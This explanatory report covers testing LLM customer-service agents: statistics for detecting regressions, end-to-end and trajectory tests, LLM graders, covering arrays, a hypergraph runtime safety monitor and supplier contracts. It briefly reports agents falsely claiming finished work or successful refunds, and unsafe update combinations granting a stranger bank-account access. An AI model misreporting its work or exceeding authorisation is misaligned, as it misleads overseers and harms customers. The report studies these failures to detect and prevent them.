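The two middle configurations are worth testing even if the shop plans to release both changes together, because customers may still end up using one of them. Suppose the shop releases both changes, and the assistant's score rises from 70 to 80. A week later, the modelling team withdraws its new prompt because of an unrelated fault. Customers now get whole pages with the old prompt, a combination that scored 64 in testing. If the team hadn't tested that combination, it would expect the score to return to 70.

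For a safety failure, the average score matters less than whether the failure happens at all. If the assistant pays a stranger in 1% of runs when both changes are active, the shop needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once ($1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$). The failure has to be possible in each of those runs, so questions about opening hours would not count.

### How many tasks the tests need

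Suppose a new version lowers the share of correctly handled cases from 80% to 77%, about the size of the loss that Anthropic eventually traced to one line in a prompt. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the test will wrongly show a difference in 5% of experiments if the two versions are equally good. It will detect a real 3-point difference in 80% of experiments.

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the true success rates and $\delta$ the difference between them. When each version gets its own random sample of tasks, the number needed per version is

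$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times (0.16 + 0.1771)}{0.03^2} \approx 2{,}940$$

The shop can save a lot by running both versions on the same tasks, because a hard task is usually hard for both. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, sets out the calculation. Only tasks that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate the versions. If these make up a share $d$ of all tasks, then

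$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

With $d = 0.10$, the new version might break 6.5% of tasks and repair 3.5%. The shop then needs about 860 tasks.

Detecting an interaction takes about four times as many runs as detecting a difference of the same size between two configurations. The interaction combines four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance, so each configuration needs about twice as many tasks. There are also twice as many configurations.

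| Aim | Design | Tasks | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a fall from 80% to 77% | Separate tasks | 2,940 per version | 5,880 |
| Detect a fall from 80% to 77% | Same tasks, 10% of outcomes differ | 860 | 1,730 |
| Detect a 3-point interaction | Separate tasks | 5,900 per configuration | 23,500 |
| Detect a 3-point interaction | Same tasks in all four configurations | 1,730 | 6,900 |

The last row assumes that the first change's effect on a task when made alone is unrelated to its effect on that task when combined with the second change. If the first change tends to break the same tasks either way, the shop needs fewer runs.

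Large interactions take far fewer runs to detect, because the number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Detecting the 20-point interaction between the whole pages and the new prompt would take only about 160 separate tasks per configuration, or 650 runs in total. A team that can't do 6,900 runs can still detect the interactions that would do the most damage.

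The estimate that 10% of outcomes will differ may be optimistic. Kotawala compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that testing both models on the same tasks reduced the number of tasks needed by a median factor of 2.15. The factor in the shop's example is 3.4. With a factor of 2.15, the shop would need about 1,370 tasks. Two versions of one assistant should agree more often than two different models, but the model's random variation adds disagreement. The shop can measure that variation by running its current version twice on the same tasks. If 8% of outcomes differ between the two runs, a changed version will probably differ from the current one on at least as many.

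Many published tests are far smaller. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) reports that if a method truly fixes 5% of tasks and breaks none, a comparison on 60 shared tasks would detect the improvement only 7.9% of the time, and reliable detection would take 157 tasks. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their authority, has 45 scenarios per comparison. When ten of them change outcome, it cannot detect differences smaller than about 18.5 percentage points. A team that finds "no significant difference" in a test this small has learned very little about whether performance fell by 3 points.

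The same gain can also be stronger evidence in one comparison than in another. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a 3.0-point gain from adding evidence to a prompt was more informative than a 3.5-point gain from choosing different video frames, because adding evidence changed fewer answers in total. The shop should therefore report how many tasks each change broke and repaired, as well as the net difference.

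All these calculations treat tasks as independent, but sixty versions of one refund request are closer to one independent task than to sixty. When Kotawala allowed for similarities among questions on the same subject, the number of unreliable rankings between neighbouring models on one leaderboard rose from four to six out of nine.

### Complete tasks and their side effects

An end-to-end test of the broken-kettle case starts with an invented customer, a £30 order in a copy of the shop's database, and a payment account that moves no real money. After the conversation, the test checks the reply and then the records. The account should show exactly one refund of £30 to the card used to buy the kettle. The order should be marked "refunded", and no other order should have changed.

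The records matter because an agent's own report of success is poor evidence. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted finished work in every run but solved the task in only 44% of them. A correct tool request isn't enough evidence either, since a payment may fail after the agent requests it.

The shop also needs tasks in which something goes wrong:

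- **No rule covers the claim.** The assistant should admit this instead of inventing a rule.
- **The payment succeeds, but the confirmation gets lost.** If the assistant simply tries again, the customer gets £60. Jarmak recommends giving each operation an identity before sending it, so that a second attempt with the same identity returns the first result. The test should cut the connection at exactly that moment.
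- **The customer returns after an hour.** The Claude Code bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for that long.
- **The rules change during the conversation.** The assistant may still have the old ones in its history.

Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-TESTER*, generated some of these tasks automatically. Their tool writes questions about the hardest passages in a collection, questions the documents can't answer, and questions about passages that no test has covered yet. They ran 3,000 questions on 24 pairings of a language model with an embedding model, and about 30% of the 72,000 runs failed. A simpler question generator produced nearly as many failures, 20,293 against 21,633. Covering more passages is still a good idea, but these counts don't measure how many distinct faults the tests found.

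Checking only the final records can miss improper steps. For example, the assistant might issue the right refund after reading another customer's orders. Huo and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole trajectory, which is the record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. The shop should use these tests mainly to catch particular forbidden actions, because a test that requires one exact sequence of steps will fail an assistant that finds a better one.

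### Judging the replies

A program can check whether the account shows £30, but checking whether the assistant explained the refund clearly and correctly is much harder. Developers often use a second language model to judge the explanation, but that model can also be wrong.

Agreement with human graders can look better than it is. Jarmak gives an example with 100 replies in which the human and the model both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree on 10. They agree 90% of the time. But each passes 90 replies, so if they had assigned their verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

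$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A random sample of replies also contains few serious faults. If 2% of replies are bad, a sample of 100 has about two, and if the grader misses one, its measured detection rate drops from 100% to 50%. To find out whether the grader catches bad replies, the shop has to collect extra bad ones.

Grading errors also make real changes harder to detect. Suppose the grader wrongly fails 10% of good replies and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. A fall in the true pass rate from 80% to 77% then appears as a fall from 74% to 71.6%. With separate samples, detecting the fall takes about 5,400 tasks per version instead of 2,940, so a more accurate grader can save thousands of runs.

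Metamorphic tests compare two outputs with each other, so they don't need a reference answer. A polite request and a blunt one about the same kettle should lead to the same refund, and so should requests in English and German. Kohl and colleagues test languages this way, comparing tool calls instead of judging the text. However, an assistant that makes the same mistake in both cases would still pass.

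### Releasing in stages

Invented customers can't cover everything real customers do, so the shop can first have the new version draft replies without sending them, then let it serve a small share of customers. Huo and colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand which actions need human approval, to watch the agent's trajectories for unusual patterns, and to prepare a way to restore the old version. Restoring it would not recover money the shop had already paid to the wrong people, but a daily limit on the new version's total refunds would reduce that risk.

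A staged release finds large faults quickly and small ones slowly. If the shop handles 1,000 cases a day and gives the new version one in twenty, detecting a fall from 80% to 77% in the share handled correctly takes about 32 days. Customers can't report a harm they don't notice, and ChatGPT's users rated the flattering version highly. The shop therefore still has to check records and replies, not just ratings, to measure the share of cases handled correctly.

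### Finding the part at fault

Jarmak reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners, among other evidence, and concluded that many failures that appear to come from the language model start elsewhere in the system. The model is easy to blame when an end-to-end task fails because it wrote the reply.

One way to find the source of a failure is to replace a component's output with an ideal one. The shop could take 100 failed cases and give the model hand-picked, correct passages. If 40 of the cases now succeed, better retrieval alone could fix up to 40% of the failures. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues developed this method in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017) and applied it to a system that writes captions for images. A visual detector lists the objects and activities it finds, a language model writes captions from that list without access to the image, and a reranker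 chooses the best caption. For 1,000 images, the researchers paid people to correct each component's output, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had not expected the reranker to matter most. Correcting the detector raised the share of satisfactory captions but slightly lowered the scores for language (from 4.51 to 4.43) and common sense (from 0.957 to 0.942), so improving one part made the whole system worse in some respects. Nushi and colleagues attribute this to entanglement between the detector and the language model. The interaction is small in the overall figures, though. Correcting each component separately produced gains that add up to 27.5 points, while correcting them all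 together gained 29.1. These gains also come from nearly perfect components, which may be impossible to build.

Ablation, which removes components one at a time, can mislead when two of them do the same job. If the shop has two safety filters that catch the same harmful replies, removing either one alone changes nothing, and a team might conclude that it needs neither. Testing all four combinations would prevent this mistake.

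An agent's false report is hard to trace to its cause. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that her refund has gone through when the payment failed. The harness may have dropped the error message, in which case the model's report matched the information it had. Or the model may have received the message and reported success anyway. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the false report alone doesn't show which happened, and proposes keeping the model fixed while changing how the harness stores or summarises the failed result. If the false reports stop when the full error message stays in the history, the shop should repair the harness first.

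Developers would like a model to read the record of a failed run and identify the mistake. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark that labels the earliest mistake responsible for each failure. Its short records average 9 steps and its long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short | Right step, short | Right agent, long | Right step, long |
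|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Huo and colleagues describe the accuracy of leading models in the original 2025 study as "miserable". These newer models do far better than guessing, and Opus 5 names the right agent in four out of five long records. That is accurate enough to help an engineer decide where to look first, but not to repair a system automatically. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 28 long records, which would make the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 at finding the right step a single record. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that all the failures come from agents that ran on GPT-4o, and current agents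 may fail in other ways.

Models may contain more information about the mistake than their written answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models. For Qwen 7B, the classifier found the step with the mistake in 47.6% of short records, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3%. Only the classifier had learned from labelled failures, which may account for part of the difference.

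The benchmark assumes that each failure has one earliest mistake, and better models won't remove that difficulty. When Bob gained access to the bank account, neither update was a mistake by itself, so no single step is the right answer. For a failure like that, the four-configuration test gives a clearer result than any reading of the record.

### Are end-to-end tests worth the cost?

Engineers have long objected that end-to-end tests are slow, give different results from one run to the next, and don't show which part failed. Language models make all three problems worse. Detecting a 3-point fall on shared tasks would cost the shop less than $100 at five cents a run. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task on difficult command-line work, and at that price the same test would cost about $8,000 and a test for a 3-point interaction about $32,000.

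Kohl and colleagues recommend the traditional pyramid of many component tests, fewer integration tests and very few end-to-end tests. They report faster diagnosis and better coverage but acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative. The Claude Code team, by contrast, prefers end-to-end tests to all others.

The two positions conflict only if we must choose one kind of test. A component test can show within seconds that the refund tool pays the wrong sum, and an end-to-end test is a wasteful way to find that out. But component tests cannot show that whole pages need a different prompt. Because no interface fully describes a language model, passing the lower layers of tests is weaker evidence that the shop's assistant works than it would be for conventional software.

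The number of tasks needed also depends on the size of the fault the shop wants to find. If a change breaks one in ten of the tasks that normally succeed, a set of 50 such tasks will almost certainly include at least one that the change broke ($1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 0.995$). The shop can run those 50 after every change and keep the 860-task comparison for versions it intends to release.

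## How can testing keep up as parts change and combinations multiply?

The shop's 50 quick tasks check a single configuration of the assistant, the one that runs today. An agent that updates its own harness accumulates many versions of its notes, prompts and tools, and a later request may bring any of them together. Zhang and colleagues, who found the unsafe pairs and triples of updates, also give a formula for counting the combinations. If an agent has $d$ kinds of component and $n$ stored states of each, the number of ways to combine states of at least two kinds is

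$$\sum_{k=2}^{d}\binom{d}{k}n^k$$

A system with three kinds of part (memory, prompts and tools) and 20 states of each has 3 × 20² = 1,200 pairs and 20³ = 8,000 triples, or 9,200 combinations in all. Adding one prompt creates 20 + 20 = 40 more pairs and 20² = 400 more triples, or 440 more combinations.

Detecting a 20-point interaction between two changes took about 650 runs in the shop's example. At that rate, testing all 1,200 pairs would take 780,000 runs. They would cost $39,000 at five cents each, or about $3.6 million at GPT-6 Astra's price for difficult command-line tasks. The formula also misses some combinations because it counts at most one state of each kind, while an agent may retrieve several notes for one task. Including pairs of the same kind would add another 570 pairs.

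Most of these combinations are harmless or will never occur, so nobody needs to test them all. Engineers have four main ways to cope.

| Response | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial testing | Failures that depend on any two settings, or any three if the team pays for more tests | 400 tests for all 1,200 pairs | Larger combinations, and failures that occur only in some runs |
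| Monitoring active combinations | Unsafe actions, just before they take effect | 20 to 33 seconds per task in one experiment | Combinations the monitor doesn't know about, and answers that are merely poor |
| Contracts | Inputs and outputs that break a stated promise | Writing the promises and measuring how often each part keeps them | Harm from parts that all keep their promises |
| Fewer interactions by design | Whole groups of combinations, before anyone has to test them | Lost features and flexibility | Faults in the connections that remain |

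### Covering every pair with a few tests

Every test of the complete assistant exercises many pairs of components at once. Suppose the shop has three versions each of its retriever, language model, prompt and filter, which can form 3⁴ = 81 different assistants. Nine of them are enough to try every pair of versions:

| Test | Retriever | Model | Prompt | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
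| 2 | A | B | B | B |
| 3 | A | C | C | C |
| 4 | B | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | B | C | A |
| 6 | B | C | A | B |
| 7 | C | A | C | B |
| 8 | C | B | A | C |
| 9 | C | C | B | A |

In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs of letters appears exactly once. Engineers call such a table a covering array. If only test 6 fails, the cause could be any of the six pairs in that row or a larger combination, so the shop would need a few more tests to find it. The nine tests also include a third of all possible triples, though the table isn't designed to cover them.

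The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of settings. *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) gives the now-standard example of 13 settings with three values each. These have 3¹³ = 1,594,323 combinations, but 15 tests cover all 702 pairs of values. Changing one setting at a time from a default would take 27 tests and cover only 390 of the pairs. For 40 settings, 21 tests cover every pair.

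The method works less well when each setting has many values. An agent with 20 prompts, 20 notes and 20 tools needs at least 400 tests, because each pairing of a prompt with a note needs its own test. A well-chosen set of 400 also covers every pair that involves a tool, but only 5% of the triples. Adding a prompt then requires 20 more tests, although it creates 440 new pairs and triples.

Whether testing all pairs of settings is enough depends on how many settings it takes to trigger a typical fault. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw depended on four conditions. In an early web browser and web server,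 one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. The US standards institute NIST, on its page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, calls this pattern the "interaction rule" and recommends covering combinations of four to six settings for strong assurance.

For 20 settings with ten values each, one tool covers every pair in 180 tests, but Kuhn and colleagues estimate that covering every combination of four may take 20,000. Their data come from failures that somebody noticed and described well enough to analyse. A failure that needs ten conditions would happen rarely and might never be reported.

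*An Evaluation of Monte Carlo-Based Hyper-Heuristic for Interaction Testing*, a 2020 study of train-control software, had less reassuring results. Tests covering all pairs caught 52% of deliberately inserted faults on average, and tests covering all combinations of four caught only 60%. Because the improvement was so small, many of the missed faults probably depended on something else, such as timing. Kuhn and colleagues had warned that their argument requires settings with few values and software that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events.

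### Does the interaction rule hold for language models?

An AI agent doesn't fit either condition well. A prompt can take endless forms, and an agent's behaviour depends on a long sequence of messages and tool results. When a setting has too many values to test, testers usually divide the values into groups and try one from each, assuming that all values in a group have the same effect.

That assumption can fail for a language model. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2025) changed only the order of the four options in multiple-choice questions. Six of the 24 possible orders are enough to put any three options in every relative order. In several cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answer in at least half of the reordered versions. The model is very old and newer ones may be steadier, but the test shows that a difference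 a tester would ignore can change a model's answer.

Randomness means that testing requires more runs. If the shop's assistant fails in 10% of runs with a certain model and prompt, the shop needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Repeating each of the 15 tests in the standard example 29 times would take 435 runs, which is still feasible.

A more basic problem is that some failures may not be caused by any small set of components. *TCARD* (2026) presents a method for screening 15 optional prompt components in 21 runs. Each run includes exactly three components, partly because there is evidence that models follow instructions less reliably as the number of instructions grows. If a prompt fails because it contains 15 instructions, no particular pair or triple causes the failure, and every triple could pass when tested on its own.

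Kuhn and colleagues counted how many settings typically combine to trigger failures in older software, but nobody seems to have done the same for systems built on language models. Zhang and colleagues found 18 failures that required three updates together, so testing pairs is not enough, but they did not test larger combinations. According to *TestifAI* (2026), earlier uses of combinatorial testing in deep learning concentrated on producing varied inputs rather than predicting how interactions affect behaviour. For now, a covering array is a good way for the shop to choose which configurations to test, but passing those tests doesn't justify the confidence that the interaction rule provides for conventional software.

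### Checking only the combinations a run uses

Zhang and colleagues instead wait to check a combination until it is about to matter. Their monitor keeps a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two points. Each point is one version of a note, prompt, skill or tool, and each link joins versions of different kinds that might affect an action together. Links between pairs could not represent the failures that occur only when three updates combine.

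In the case of Bob and the bank account, the monitor would work as follows:

1. The agent adds Bob to the authorised group. The monitor adds the new prompt to the network and looks up which stored items are related to it, following at most three steps.
2. It proposes combinations that include the new prompt. A small language model discards the implausible ones and keeps the link between Bob's membership and the new account in memory.
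3. A request arrives, and the monitor notes which items the agent uses. Whenever an item becomes active, it looks only at the links that include that item.
4. When both ends of the link are active, a safety checker examines the planned action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

The researchers tested the monitor on the pairs from their earlier experiment, 43 of which produced unsafe behaviour without monitoring. They compared the monitor with checking every action and with two methods from other researchers, SHE and HarnessLens, which test each update before the agent keeps it. SHE re-evaluates the whole harness, while HarnessLens tests only the behaviour the update is likely to affect.

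| Method | Failures remaining, out of 43 | Actions checked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 1 | 100% | 80.5 to 139.5 s |
| SHE | 12 | none during use | 77.1 to 137.8 s |
| HarnessLens | 14 | none during use | 17.4 to 33.8 s |
| Hypergraph monitor | 3 | 20.1 to 33.6% | 19.8 to 32.5 s |

With the hypergraph monitor, the highest remaining failure rate among eligible pairs on any benchmark was 1.27%, on AgentDojo, where it had been 14%. SHE is the closest of these methods to running the shop's end-to-end tests after every update. It missed more than a quarter of the failures, probably because a retest exercises only the combinations its tasks activate.

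The checker used the same criterion for unsafe behaviour that the benchmark used to count failures, an advantage a company would not have. The experiment therefore shows that the monitor calls the checker at the right moments, but not that a checker would detect a harm nobody had defined beforehand. The monitor also can't check a combination that is missing from its network. Zhang and colleagues designed the network for larger combinations too, but they report results only for pairs.

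The evidence for the claim that the hypergraph monitor preserves the agent's usefulness is incomplete. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 59.2% of the tasks with this monitor and 58.6% when the checker examined every action. Without a figure for the unmonitored agent, we can't tell how many tasks failed because of the monitoring.

The shop could use such a monitor to stop a refund to a stranger, because a delay of 20 or 30 seconds is acceptable for refunds. The monitor would not help with whole policy pages and the old prompt, because they make the answers worse without causing any forbidden action.

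### Contracts between components

A contract lets a team test its component without trying it with every version of the others. The contract states what the component guarantees about its output, provided its input meets certain assumptions. For example, the shop's retriever might guarantee that it returns every current rule that applies, provided the question is in English and concerns a single order. If the retriever's guarantee covers everything the language model's contract assumes, either team can change its component as long as the component still meets its contract.

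In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose such contracts for AI agents and attach a probability to each guarantee. Their example is a care robot that must visit three residents, check on them and bring water if needed. One layer checks the robot's plan against its instructions and the home's rules. Another checks whether conditions allow the plan, and blocks a visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A third controls the robot's movement to prevent collisions. Each layer's guarantee is the assumption that the next layer relies on.

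Suppose the plan is acceptable 95% of the time. When it is, the check on conditions works 94% of the time, and when both have worked, the robot moves safely 96% of the time. The probability that everything is safe is

$$0.95 \times 0.94 \times 0.96 \approx 0.857$$

These figures are illustrative, but they show how three good layers can still produce a system that is unsafe one time in seven. The second and third probabilities must be measured on cases where the earlier layers worked. Measured alone, those layers might succeed only 90% and 92% of the time, because they would also receive bad plans that the first layer normally stops.

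If a company knows only the layers' separate success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, it can still calculate a minimum for the whole system. The layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time, and in the worst case these failures never coincide, so the system is safe at least 100 − 5 − 10 − 8 = 77% of the time. Bensalem and colleagues offer another formula that is meant to raise this minimum by adding back the chance that two layers fail together. It gives 83.0%, which is above the exact figure of 82.6% they calculate for the same case, so it is a maximum and isn't safe to use as a guarantee.

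One weak layer limits the whole system. If a faulty sensor lowers the check on conditions to 75%, the probability in the first calculation falls from 0.857 to 0.714. Even if the other two layers worked perfectly, it could not exceed 0.75.

Writing a contract for a language model is difficult for several reasons:

- **Meaning is hard to measure.** A contract for a motor can specify a maximum speed. No comparable scale shows how far a customer's question is from the questions the shop tested, since a small change in wording may change the meaning completely or not at all.
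- **The probabilities are hard to estimate.** The same instruction can lead to different plans, and each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps, so the usual statistical formulas for independent trials don't apply. In the robot example, an error of four points in the middle probability changes the result by about 3.6 points.
- **Layers may fail together.** If the same model writes the plan and checks it, one misunderstanding can defeat both. Using two different models helps, but they may still share faults because their makers trained them on much of the same data.
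- **Some assumptions are unknown.** *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes two text-processing components of which one depended on data from the other. The documentation didn't mention this, and developers could discover it only by reading the source code.

A system can also do harm while all its contracts hold, as Spera points out. In Bob's case, no component violates a contract unless someone has written one about who may use which account.

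Even so, contracts are worth writing for connections that a program can check, such as the amount and order number the model sends to the refund tool. A contract for the language model's judgement is closer to a record of past test results. When the model changes, the contract's wording may stay the same, but Bensalem and colleagues note that its probabilities have to be measured again.

### Leaving fewer combinations to test

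Testing is easier if fewer components can affect one another. Cutting the stored states from 20 to 10 of each kind reduces the combinations from 9,200 to 1,300, and a new state then adds 120 combinations instead of 440. The shop could delete notes that the assistant hasn't used for a month and keep each customer's notes separate, so that one customer's history cannot affect another's refund.

Narrow permissions remove dangerous combinations without removing the components. Suppose the refund tool accepts an order number, an amount and a card number from the language model. A bad passage, an old note or an unclear prompt could then make the model refund too much money or send it to the wrong card. If the tool accepts only an order number and looks up the price and the original card itself, none of those faults can change the amount or the card. The model could still refund the wrong order,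 so the tool should also check that the order belongs to the customer in the conversation.

The agent's freedom can depend on the situation too. Bensalem and colleagues describe an "autonomy envelope" that sets how independently an agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may work before somebody checks on it. The shop could let the assistant pay refunds up to £50 by itself but require approval for larger ones. It could also withhold the refund tool while the assistant reads a document from outside the company. Zhang and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Anthropic on the danger of combining powerful tools with untrusted text, which may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent.

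These limits have drawbacks. An assistant with fewer notes has to ask customers for the same details again, and one with narrower permissions passes more cases to staff. Separating components can also prevent useful interactions, such as the ten points the shop gained from whole pages and a matching prompt. It makes sense to separate components most strictly where a mistake would lose money or endanger someone, and to let the retriever, prompt and model depend on one another as long as the shop tests and releases them together.

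### When a supplier changes a component

The shop controls its prompts, but outside companies control the retriever and perhaps the model. A test result applies only to the version tested. *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, a 2025 classification of testing problems, treats the choice of model as something every test must specify.

The simplest protection is version pinning, which means requesting a particular dated release instead of whatever the supplier currently offers. The shop should record the pinned versions of the model, embedding model, search index, prompt and filter together, so that it can rebuild the exact assistant it tested. Pinning is temporary because suppliers eventually retire old models, as OpenAI did with the one Tursio had built its prompts around. It also doesn't prevent other problems on the supplier's side, such as the infrastructure faults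 at Anthropic in 2025, which lowered the quality of Claude's answers although no customer had switched models.

The shop therefore needs to repeat its tests even when it has changed nothing. Running the 50 quick tasks at five cents each would cost $2.50 a night. If random variation sets off an alarm on 5% of nights, the shop will get about 18 false alarms a year, so the test program should rerun the failed tasks before it alerts anyone.

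When a supplier releases a new version, the shop can extend its covering array instead of starting again. In the example with 13 settings of three values, a fourth version of one component creates 36 new pairs. Three tests cover them all. The first combines the new version with the first value of every other setting, the second test uses the second values, and the third uses the third. If no serious fault appears, the shop can run its four-configuration test on the old and new models, each with the old prompt and with a revised one.

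Testing is easier if suppliers cooperate. Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies an AI system, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to meet its duties under the Act. Suppliers that release components publicly under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A company that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it can also become its provider and take on the provider's duties.

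An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these rules, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as assessing people's creditworthiness or screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The shop's refund assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but a bank's system for approving loans would.

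Article 25 doesn't set a notice period for updates or require suppliers to keep old versions running. A company that wants either has to negotiate for it, whether or not the Act applies. The most useful terms for testing would be dated versions, advance notice of changes, and a period when the company can run the old and new versions on the same tasks.
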